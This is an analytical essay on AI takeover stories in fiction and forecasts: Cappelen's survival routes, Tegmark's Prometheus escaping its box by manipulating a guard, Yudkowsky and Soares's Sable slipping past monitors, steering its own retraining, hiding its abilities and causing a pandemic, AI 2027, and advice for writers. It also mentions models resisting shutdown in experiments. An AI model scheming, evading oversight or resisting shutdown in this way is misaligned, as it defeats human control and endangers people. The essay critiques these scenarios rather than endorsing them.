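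A ban gives the characters more to do. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to one if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if no small change to the system would have prevented it. Each condition can provide part of a plot. For example, an AI system that controls a port sinks a ferry. The company blames an operator, but an investigator clears him. When the company announces a fix, the investigator shows that the repaired system would do the same thing. Finally, she has to persuade rival governments to sign a treaty that each would gain from breaking. She might fail, since people often tolerate a technology that kills. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but air pollution kills about seven million people a year and no government has banned everything that causes it.

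In the ending where the machine's goals save us, Cappelen and colleagues require little of the AI. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or fly off into space and leave us alone. But they argue that developers would then go back to work on a system that stayed and was useful. *Her* ends on the night the operating systems leave, though the company that sold them would presumably still be in business. A more durable peace would need both sides to want it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be readier to coexist with people who treated them as partners and gave them rights. In a plot based on this, a negotiator promises an AI system its own computers if it helps to find the faults in its successor. The AI helps, and she spends the third act trying to make her government honor the promise.

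The last reason, effective oversight, suits a workplace drama. The night shift at a monitoring centre notices that a system's reports are slightly too neat, traces the cause and disables the system before dawn. This wouldn't end the danger, though. If the watchers have a 1% chance of a fatal mistake each year, their chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Cappelen and colleagues consider periods of thousands of years, and they add that a safe period would encourage developers to build something more powerful. An honest final scene would show the day shift arriving to continue the monitoring.

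Cappelen and colleagues also mention stranger ways to survive, such as rescue by aliens, a stalemate between rival AI systems, or incredible luck. The usual film ending, in which a hero pulls the plug on a superhuman machine, is a case of luck. People would have to be lucky again every time such a machine appeared, roughly as they are in the *Terminator* sequels.

### Defeat and the near miss

People lose only if all four protections fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare the protections to four coins that humanity tosses in turn, surviving if any lands heads. If each protection has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

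A tragedy can be built from a series of failures in which the scientists break through the barrier, the treaty talks collapse, and training gives the AI the wrong goal and the monitors miss it. Audiences may conclude from such a story that nothing could have helped, so each failure should involve somebody who could have acted differently and nearly did, such as a delegate who would have signed if one other country had. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, has two endings, so its readers can see a way out as well as a defeat.

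In a near miss, people stop the machine early, while its chance of success is still low. This gives the audience a climax that the hero can win fairly. Whether the story is also accurate depends on what happens afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, and because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

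They conclude that preventing an accident can also prevent the ban it would have caused. They don't argue that people should let every accident happen, since accidents do harm of their own and most wouldn't lead to a ban. They recommend that safety researchers also work on getting governments to act after an accident or a near miss.

A film could end in 2030, a few days after the rescue, with a meeting of the kind real companies have already held. Stan reports that after the incident of September 2026, OpenAI paused all training of its most capable models and said it would never resume training the one involved. The company later said the pause ended on October 1. In the film's last scene, the engineer who stopped the machine sits at the end of the table, still tired, while her colleagues thank her and ask when they can start again.

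## Writing takeover scenarios inside nonfiction books and forecasts

Some writers who warn against learning about AI from fiction have put fiction in their own books. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that films aren't evidence about the future. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of its three parts is a story about an invented AI called Sable. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the book's website, they advise readers not to anchor on fictional AI. They note that H. G. Wells wrote about nuclear weapons in 1914 but imagined a bomb that burned for days instead of exploding all at once.

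Some nonfiction writers include a takeover story because an abstract argument that a capable machine with the wrong goal would defeat us leaves readers wondering how it would do so. *Why did you pick this setup?*, an online note, says that some people find the danger much more real once they have imagined one particular path to ruin. But detail also makes a path seem more likely than it is, so writers need to keep readers from treating the story as evidence.

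Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* surveys the tools people use to think about the future of AI and finds none that predicts it reliably. Avin thinks these tools can still prepare people for a wider range of futures. He lists the need to entertain as a weakness of fiction. Nonfiction writers feel that need less, and they can interrupt the story to tell readers which parts to distrust.

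### A fable with no ending

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows". Some sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to look after the old and the young and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder bird, proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that taming sounds very difficult and finding an egg is hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off, but two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming and soon discover how hard it is without an owl to practise on.

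Bostrom doesn't reveal what happens next, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers. The fable's only point is that the flock is doing things in the wrong order. Nobody will mistake a story about talking birds for a forecast, and because it has no ending, it can't make any particular ending feel likely.

The fable assumes that the AI will be dangerous, which is the point most in dispute. Readers know that owls eat sparrows, but nobody knows in advance what an AI system will want, and developers have far more influence over that than sparrows have over an owl's instincts. The fable is also out of date in giving the sparrows no owl to practice on. In 2014 safety researchers had nothing like an owl to work with, but they now have plenty of present-day models, which are comparable to owlets. They don't yet know whether methods that control these models will still work on more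 capable ones.

### The team that takes over the world

The physicist Max Tegmark begins *Life 3.0* (2017) with a far more detailed story, which Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omegas, has built an AI called Prometheus that is best at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself for the first time, and by two in the afternoon it has far exceeded their benchmarks. That night it starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. The Omegas earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend renting computers, and they reinvest the money about every eight hours. They stop expanding at around $1 million a day to avoid attention.

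Because the story gives specific figures, readers can check its arithmetic. Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day. If the Omegas start with $18,000 on Friday evening, they have $144,000 on Saturday evening and about $1.15 million on Sunday evening, a profit of roughly $1 million on the second day. In the story, they spend most of a day's $1 million profit on making an animated film that they watch on Sunday night. The timetable therefore works with a starting sum that such a team could easily find. The arithmetic doesn't show whether an AI could improve that much in a day.

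The Omegas would rather sell computer games, but their security specialist talks them out of it. A game needs full access to the customer's computer, and Prometheus could hide something in the code that lets it escape. They aren't sure how its goals will change as it redesigns itself, so they keep it off the internet. They run its other programs inside "Pandora's Box", a simulated computer with almost no features. For a transcription task, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out, and then the Omegas erase the memory. Games and most other software can't be confined this way, which costs them a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they make films instead.

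This is the most useful part of the story for a writer, because the precautions take time and readers can see why a less patient team, or a rival a month behind, would skip them.

The films make the Omegas rich within months. As Impett summarizes in *Prometheus Wired*, Prometheus then sets off a technology boom by feeding research reports to human engineers, manipulates elections through online media, and finally creates a world state run by the company. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, most people end up much better off, and Tegmark asks whether this is the future readers want.

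In the first version, Prometheus always obeys the Omegas, so they are the ones who take over the world. In a later chapter, Tegmark tells a misaligned version in which Prometheus escapes by manipulating one of its guards, a widower. Telling the story twice from the same starting point shows readers that the first outcome wasn't inevitable. But they meet the obedient Prometheus first and spend longer with it, so they may well remember it as a tool.

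### Sable and the notes that came with it

In the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, a company called Galvanic gives its new model, Sable, a large set of maths problems and lets it think for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers rather than words, and produces over a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to get through a trillion. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes much of the plot in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

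Galvanic has half a dozen clever tricks for training its models not to escape, and has tested them all on earlier models. But its new model, Sable, spends so long thinking about how to think that it ends up reasoning in something like a different language, and one of the tricks fails to raise an alarm when it should. Because the trick had worked on weaker models, the story doesn't need a villain or a careless engineer to explain the failure.

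Sable knows that Galvanic will train it the next day on its answers, so while solving some of the problems it repeats the thoughts it wants the training to reinforce in its future copies. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, but doesn't, because the proof would attract attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model the company is making with one of Sable's own design. Sable also builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves, and the story ends in human extinction.

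In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the notes on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn’t a prediction" and warn readers not to fixate on it. Each choice they made may seem plausible alone, but a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They think the ending is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an accurate story would be a bad one, because the real future will probably be full of strange details that nobody would believe in a novel. A writer describing the present to someone from 1925 would have to explain social media and obesity, and also the world that produced them. They therefore call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They set it close to the present because that was easier to write, though they aren't confident that events will come so soon.

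They adjusted the speed for the same reason. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" course from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to the superintelligence of its last. They consider this entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. As an example of real events that would seem implausible in fiction, they cite the week when xAI's chatbot was calling itself Hitler while the company launched an anime companion and won a Defense Department contract.

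The slower takeover also gives the story a middle, which a sudden one would lack. Readers who take Sable's pace as a forecast will underestimate how fast Yudkowsky and Soares think a takeover could happen. The notes prevent that mistake, but only for readers who look them up after finishing the book.

Drama also influenced the portrayal of the company, Galvanic. According to a list in the notes, Galvanic is fairly careful in order to "provide a challenge to Sable." It is still not careful enough, partly for the sake of realism.

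Yudkowsky and Soares often give Sable several options in the story to show that blocking one wouldn't have saved anyone. This is a good way to write a capable opponent, but the options aren't independent, since they all depend on Sable having the wrong goal and acting on it undetected. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story's details.

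They wanted to write ten stories, or a hundred, but had no time or space, so the notes sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more general kind of AI. In another, progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it comes up. Things are mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, the AI systems become able to push humanity aside if they work together.

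### Retelling Sable in 40 minutes

AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adapted the story for part of a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. The video's makers published a list of what they changed and why. To save time, they simplified or cut several plot points, including the set of maths problems and the waves of the pandemic. They made other changes so that Sable would resemble a scaled-up version of current language models.

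| Feature of Sable | In the book | In the video |
|---|---|---|
| How it reasons | In lists of 16,384 numbers | In tokens, the words and word fragments that current models use |
| How it uses many chips | As one mind that shares memories | As many separate copies |
| How it changes itself | By steering what Galvanic's next round of training will reinforce | By fine-tuning itself directly |

The video's makers don't consider the book's choices unrealistic. They wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a new kind of AI.

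The video's Sable needs fewer inventions, so its story is more probable in that respect. But each change creates a new problem for the plot. A machine that reasons in words leaves a record that its developers could read, so the writer has to explain why they don't, or why reading it doesn't help. Separate copies have to coordinate, and a guard could intercept their messages. These problems are good for a film because they give the humans something to find.

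80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a web page that accompanies the video, lists research behind individual steps of the story, such as experiments in which models resisted shutdown or seemed to notice that they were being tested. It also links to critics of the book. Any film-maker could easily copy this safeguard. However, none of the studies shows a system going through the whole sequence.

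### A forecast in successive periods

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) differs from these stories because its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published a shorter scenario in 2021 that anticipated several developments, including American controls on chip exports. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

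The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw everything away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game) and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the result to make it engaging, and his colleagues credit him with the fun parts.

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up AI research, and each one helps build the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best model is misaligned, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it. The AI systems spend the following years winning people's trust, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological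 weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pulls back and the company builds a safer system, but a few people end up controlling it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later scenario, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

Writing forwards, one period at a time, partly protects against bending events towards a climax, because at each step the writers have to ask what would probably happen next, not what the last scene needs. They say they wrote the first ending, the race, without aiming for any particular outcome. They wrote the second, the slowdown, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and it took several attempts. The slowdown is weaker evidence about what would happen, because they were looking for a route to a result they had already chosen.

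*AI 2027 as sci fi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the AI 2027 team for assuming that people could align a superintelligence. If nobody can, the only stories left are that people build it and die or that they don't build it, and neither is as interesting. The suspicion that the assumption serves the story is reasonable, because a hopeful ending needs it. But any such story has to assume something about whether alignment is possible, and the assumption that it's impossible is no better established.

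### The year in the title

Many readers took the title to mean that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note clarifying that they didn't know exactly when it would arrive. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

The mode of a forecast, its most likely year, can be years earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

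On the day of publication, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had kept 2027 even though their medians had moved later. But the scenario's title gave a single year without probabilities, and far more people saw the title than read the explanation.

### How the forecast has fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story's first year with real events. Most qualitative predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. Progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the team had expected the best score on a well-known coding test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%.

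The team used this pace to re-date the rest of the story. The story's takeoff fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate later, to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

Later checks moved the dates in the other direction. They used different measures, so the results aren't points on a single curve.

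| Check | What the team compared with the story | Result | What it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the story's pace | A takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | An updated set of measurable predictions | Roughly 70–90% of the pace | At 75%, AI that can replace a company's programmers in mid-2027 |
| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up AI progress | Five months ahead of the story | AI that can replace its researchers, probably in 2027 |

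In August, the AI Futures Project also graded the story's political predictions. It found the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but not the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as predicted. The prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind was about right. The story also said that OpenBrain would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The team wasn't sure how to grade this, because the real companies weren't yet secure against AI agents, and the security scale it had used had no obvious place for such agents.

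*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the November result. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of the team's forecasters now expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

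The result depends heavily on METR's two figures. If AI were responsible for half of the extra speed, it would make progress 1.45 times as fast, not 1.7. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

The date in the title looked too early in February and about right by November. The part about AI speeding up its own development has held up best, and it also structures the story.

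### Can a story stand in for a testable argument?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the whole practice. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they are replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because their critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They complain that nearly every chapter of the book is a story or opens with one. The chapter that explains why AI systems would end up with alien goals has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, but almost no experimental results.

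Their deeper complaint is that no observation could count against the theory. If an AI system behaves badly, that supports the theory, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues are right about the proportions of that chapter and that an allegory is hard to refute. When Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to young dragons that will one day look at each other, nod and roast their owners, Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons mature. The same objection applies to the fable of owls raised by sparrows. A fable can explain what a claim means, but it can't give a reason to believe it.

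The comparison to a colleague who brings cookies is less convincing. We trust her partly because we know a great deal about people, and because nobody made her bring them. Developers train a chatbot repeatedly until it sounds friendly, so it is more like a colleague who would lose her job if she stopped baking. Its friendliness is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do with more power.

Readers replying to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum added that some of the feared behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable. One also pointed out that people dismiss such behaviour as artificial when researchers produce it in an experiment. This explains why evidence is scarce, but Yudkowsky and Soares still need to say what they would expect to see in weaker systems and what would change their minds.

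*AI 2027* is much less open to this objection. Writing out the whole story made the team notice questions they hadn't considered. The scenario is also concrete because, *AI 2027* argues, claims about the future are often too vague for people to work out years later who was right. The team had published a graph of the length of coding tasks AI systems could complete, but its curve contained an error. In their first grading, progress was at 66% of the pace on the faulty curve but 104% of the pace their model actually predicted. The mistake could be found because the forecast was more specific than "AI will improve quickly".

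But the team has so far been able to grade only the early chapters, which are the same for both endings. Correct predictions about revenue and coding in 2025 and 2026 therefore don't favor either the ending in which everyone dies or the one in which almost everyone lives. They support the forecast of fast progress, but they don't test whether the committee would find its model misaligned or what the model would do next, which are the claims that Barnett and colleagues dispute.

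### From a forecast to a plan

In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI development and monitor each other. People spend a cautious decade learning to align AI systems, and because of the agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Someone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could think the team moved its forecast back by thirteen years.

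Writing a plan as a story exposes it to the same kind of checking. One reader noticed that a footnote had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. The team presumably meant 200 times, which is growth of about 70% a year. A more serious criticism, in a separate comment, was that the story considers many policies but never has the American government take over the AI companies, which the reader thought would be legal and might be popular with voters. Readers might not notice that omission in a list of recommendations, but in a story set during an election campaign, they can ask why no candidate proposes taking over the companies.

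Vivid detail can mislead in a hopeful story too. A treaty that lasts ten years in the story may seem more achievable than it is, even though the team claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

### Writing many stories instead of one

AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to produce the many stories that Yudkowsky and Soares had no room for. Its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out to collect short, concrete histories of the future, partly "to decrease bias in thinking about the future". The writers draft a story, ask others to criticize whatever seems unrealistic, revise it, and repeat until there is little criticism left. At a workshop, AI Impacts suggested asking questions such as "Wouldn’t the US government do something at that point?" The project also tests abstract views, because someone who believes in a certain kind of disaster or safe outcome has to write at least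 one version that holds up under such questions.

AI Impacts' larger collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, adds well-known novels and films that seem plausible enough in some respect to be worth thinking about. Readers can sort it by theme or by type of scenario, such as a fast takeoff or a government project. Each work can have a rating for how useful it is to people thinking about the future. The rating, which AI Impacts calls very rough, combines realism with ease of reading.

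A reader who goes through twenty of these stories will find it harder to believe that the future must look like *The Terminator*, or like Sable. But the share of stories that end badly isn't an estimate of the risk, because AI Impacts had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, and the novels and films are there because they were famous or somebody recommended them. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, is more systematic. It varies whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or several control the technology, and builds five scenarios with two endings each. This covers the possibilities more evenly, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the endings.

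Revising a story until nobody objects can also make it less realistic. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the real future will contain things no reader would believe, critics will ask the writer to remove those things. A workshop in 2021 would probably have rejected a story in which a chatbot called itself Hitler in the same week that its maker won a defence contract, though this later happened.

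## What AI safety writers advise novelists and screenwriters

Few AI safety writers have the time or talent to write a novel, so some have advised novelists and screenwriters on what to try or avoid. Their advice appears in blog posts, comment threads and the appendix of a 2001 technical paper, and some of it is contradictory.

### Film clichés in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI, includes a page of film clichés about AI. On screen, an AI speaks perfect English but disastrously misreads its orders. It always has to ask what tears are, yet it understands subtler feelings, such as the desire to persuade someone, without help. An AI that turns evil acquires every negative human emotion at once. One that didn't react to thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator. When an AI has an awful realization, it happens at a speed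 the audience can follow, never in a microsecond or over a century.

Most of these clichés portray AI as a human mind with a few parts removed. Yudkowsky traces the habit to drama, whose most visible plot is a conflict between two human wills. But our ancestors evolved resentment because status in the tribe affected who got food and mates, and a machine doesn't share that history. He guarantees that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity wouldn't make speeches about how people, like the dinosaurs, had become obsolete.

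That guarantee looks too strong now. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes many villains' speeches. An early chatbot threatened to blackmail a user even though it had no evolutionary history. A present-day system could well make the dinosaur speech, but the speech wouldn't be good evidence of why it was attacking. The cliché about tears has become even less realistic, since any chatbot can explain why people cry. Writers can still use the list to catch human feelings they gave a machine without noticing.

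Yudkowsky considers two clichés fairly realistic: a spaceship's computer that can beat any of the crew at chess, and a newly created AI that can take over the world's computer network in five minutes, because people are bad at network security. However, a takeover that fast leaves no time for a second act.

In an appendix on particular films, he calls *The Matrix* excellent but says its AIs aren't realistic as minds. He is inconsistent about Skynet. Early on he counts it among the "Evil Hollywood AIs", but in the appendix he says the enemy machines in the *Terminator* films have too little personality to qualify.

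Yudkowsky's most useful note is about the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. In the cinema version, it learns human behaviour by spending time with John Connor, the boy it protects. In a cut scene, John takes out its chip, flips a switch that allows it to learn, and tells it to learn human behaviour. Yudkowsky thinks the longer version explains events much better, but that the shorter one is the better film because it has more emotional impact.

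Yudkowsky finds the same trade-off in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most of humanity lives as software. Egan's characters still think much as people do, but Yudkowsky found it hard to sympathize with them and took over a year to work out which one was the tragic figure. None of them is smarter than a human, because an author would have to be that smart to portray one. Writers can, however, spend a month on a plan that a fictional machine comes up with in a second.

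### Small ideas instead of slogans

*AI Fables*, the 2023 post that asked for a fable about learned goals, also discusses what fiction should teach, starting from a list of messages that Holden Karnofsky wanted people to spread, such as that AI systems could behave deceptively and that alignment research is great. The post's writer, who is "allergic to propaganda", would rather give readers smaller ideas and let them reach their own conclusions. These smaller ideas include instrumental goals but not the greatness of alignment research. They also suit fiction better, because a story consists of details.

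Some of the suggested ideas concern how AI works, such as the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a neural network. Others concern how AI systems might think. They could be alien, or they could imitate someone with goals without having any of their own. The list also includes ways things could go wrong, such as the treacherous turn. The last ideas are about society, where companies could enter an arms race that none of them wants, or people could wrongly grant an AI rights that make it harder to control.

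This is good advice, but the choice of ideas itself steers the reader. Nearly everything on the list helps explain why AI might be dangerous. A reader who learns about instrumental goals and treacherous turns but never hears why a system might not pursue power has no basis for concluding anything else. A writer who wants readers to think for themselves could have a likeable character raise the best objection and be right about something.

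One commenter suggested a news story that already works as a fable, in which an Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation. It worked so well as a fable that journalists reported it as a real event, but the officer who had told the story soon explained that it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation.

In the comments, Damon Sasi, who had discussed the post's ideas with its writer, asked for a different kind of story, in which a character faces a threat to the whole world "while still mostly going about a day-to-day life". Heroes in fiction usually fight such threats all day. In reality, people who worry about AI or nuclear war spend most of their time among others who don't, and who may find them a bit strange. Sasi thinks a character's inner life can show readers how to cope with such a fear.

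His request also solves a practical problem. If the takeover itself is too short to fill a second act, the character's life can fill it. For example, she goes to her sister's wedding, where somebody asks what she does for a living and she has to decide how much to say. The risk is that the film becomes about her worry and viewers learn nothing about the machine itself.

Sasi also proposed a writing competition. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* describes some entries from a later contest, including an illustrated, rhyming fable about how AI works and why it is hard to interpret. Another entry was a set of short comic scripts in which charming, useful AI tools accidentally end the world.

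### Russell's rule and newer appeals

Stuart Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that he refuses interviews until the publication agrees not to illustrate them with a Terminator. He has also commented on scenes from *Terminator 2*, *Ex Machina*, *Jexi*, *WALL-E* and *Black Mirror* in Penguin's video *AI Expert Stuart Russell Breaks Down Artificial Intelligence in Films & TV*.

Fortson finds the rule slightly ironic, because Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film made with the Future of Life Institute. In it, swarms of palm-sized drones carrying explosives hunt down student protesters and members of Congress. The drones kill the people their users want dead rather than rebelling, so the film is about misuse. Russell's choice shows how much easier misuse is to film, since there is a weapon to show and a culprit to look for. The film gives little guidance to someone writing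 about a machine that kills without being told to.

More recently, writers have asked for more fiction rather than less of the wrong kind. Jovellanos (2025), in *Why AI Safety Needs More Science Fiction*, suggests that solutions to the alignment problem might first appear in a story. As evidence, she says that Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites and Neal Stephenson described the metaverse before either existed. To judge science fiction's record, we would also need to count its failed predictions.

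Her better argument is that writing fiction forces the writer to be specific. An engineer can summarize an AI's goals in a formula, but someone writing a story about it "can't hide behind abstract utility functions" and has to decide what it does to a particular person at a particular moment. Her example is less convincing, because she reads HAL's refusal to obey Dave as a failure of inner alignment, while Clarke blamed HAL's orders rather than a goal it had learned.

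The curriculum for the fiction challenge she proposed includes Alyssia J's *Revision Tips & Checklists for AI Safety Fiction*, which offers about sixty questions and recommends revising a draft one layer at a time, starting with any layer. Most of the questions, such as whether each scene changes the situation, would suit any novel. The warning signs it lists are more relevant to AI safety, and include an AI that is inherently good or evil, technology whose workings are glossed over, and conflicts that end too easily.

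Some of her questions could lead a writer away from accuracy, such as whether the story has enough complications and reversals, whether tension escalates, and whether the story offers hope. The easiest way to answer yes to all three is to write a thriller with a beatable machine. Alyssia J's companion guide, *Brainstorming AI Safety Fiction*, recommends a method from a book on suspense, in which the writer starts with a moving idea and then nudges it towards conflict. Her example is a therapist who realizes that one of her patients is an AI. This is sound craft, but it also introduces good-story bias into the plot.

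Some of the advice is about stories for AI models rather than human readers. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes a proposal to give models a million stories about well-behaved AIs.

### Comparing the screen with researchers' demands

The most systematic attempt to identify what screen fiction leaves out about AI is *Untold AI*, a 2018 series of posts by Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about technology in science fiction. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel (2020) explains that most people know AI mainly from films and TV series, so he wanted to know which stories they had been missing.

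Noessel began this work with colleagues at a retreat in Norway, in the hotel where Garland had filmed *Ex Machina*. He then compiled a list of about 120 films, series and single episodes, dating from 1927 (*Metropolis*) to 2017. For each, he noted the lesson a viewer could reasonably draw about real AI, for example that it "will seek to subjugate us". He also read manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI and condensed them into one list of demands. Finally, he linked each lesson to any demands it illustrated. For example, he linked the lesson about subjugation to the demands that an AI's goals should match ours and that AI shouldn't do things we don't want.

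Noessel found 22 of the demands on screen but did not find 27 others. He sorted them into five groups and suggested why films neglect some of them.

| What researchers wanted | Example found on screen | Examples missing from the screen | Noessel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To build the right AI | Its goals match ours | It explains its reasons and says how confident it is | Films show good and bad machines but rarely how they became so |
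| To build it in the right way | People study the psychology of AI | Research gets funding, and a wider range of experts takes part | Building things is slow and repetitive to watch |
| To manage the risks | Governments ban autonomous weapons | People find ways to measure risk and settle who is liable | Films show what goes wrong, while researchers want to prevent it |
| To monitor AI systems | Someone watches for malicious AI | New measures show when a system is becoming dangerous | Viewers must understand the AI before they can follow its monitor |
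| To give the public an accurate picture | None | Legislators learn about AI, and nobody overhypes it | This is advice on how to tell stories, not a subject for one |

He also blames a feedback loop in which producers approve what audiences accept, and audiences learn about AI from what those producers make. Because audiences know little about AI, they accept a computer that becomes conscious after someone spills champagne on it, as in *Electric Dreams*.

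He also counted 12 lessons that appear on screen but not in the manifestos, although *Untold AI* describes only 11. They include the ideas that AI is simply evil, that it develops feelings by accident, that it wants to become human, and that people will always be able to tell it from a person. The one he likes least is that a hostile AI will learn to value life because humans are so lovable. He adds that about 74% of the AIs on screen are robots, whereas the main danger is an intelligence whose goals don't match ours, whether or not it has a body.

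The numbers depend on many decisions that Noessel made alone, so the study is best read as a careful designer's view of the field in 2018. He says he condensed the manifestos according to his own interpretation, which is open to debate. He counted each of the five *Terminator* films on his list separately but treated decades of *Doctor Who* as a single entry. When he added two more manifestos, including one he had helped to write, the number of missing demands rose to 29.

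Noessel's list of missing stories is partly out of date. He set aside the lesson that AI can copy itself and multiply any fault, because he considered it secondary. Now that companies run many copies of one model, a shared fault looks like one of the more useful things a film could show. He also wrote that an AI will mostly be what people program it to be, and none of the demands on his list is specifically about a goal that a system learns by itself, which is the story *AI Fables* asked for.

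Other gaps have started to close. *Artificial* is a feature film about people building AI, a subject Noessel thought would hardly work on screen outside a montage. He was also puzzled that nobody had made a drama about monitoring, given how well police and courtroom series do. OpenAI's slow shutdown of an agent in September 2026 could provide the plot for an episode of such a drama.

His story prompts are the most enjoyable part of the study. In one, Sherlock Holmes is an AI and Watson is the slower human who looks after him. Watson discovers that Holmes created Moriarty for job security. This is a good misalignment plot because a detective that wants to solve as many cases as possible has a reason to create more. In another prompt, five spaceships set out for a distant star, each with an AI shaped by its crew. Four crews die, each from a different risk they failed to manage, and the slowest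 and most cautious ship arrives. That plot lets viewers compare several failures, which a film with one machine can't do. In a third, a detective who distrusts technology investigates misbehaving AIs for weary clients, until an AI hires him.

### Where the advice conflicts

Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a novel about AI to find an audience. In *VIRTUA*, a post about his novel of that name, Olsberg recalls that his first book about an out-of-control AI became a bestseller in Germany in 2007, when he had no idea how an AI could really get out of control. He wrote *VIRTUA* with a much better understanding of the problem and considers it probably his most realistic AI novel. One author's career can't show whether realism drives readers away.

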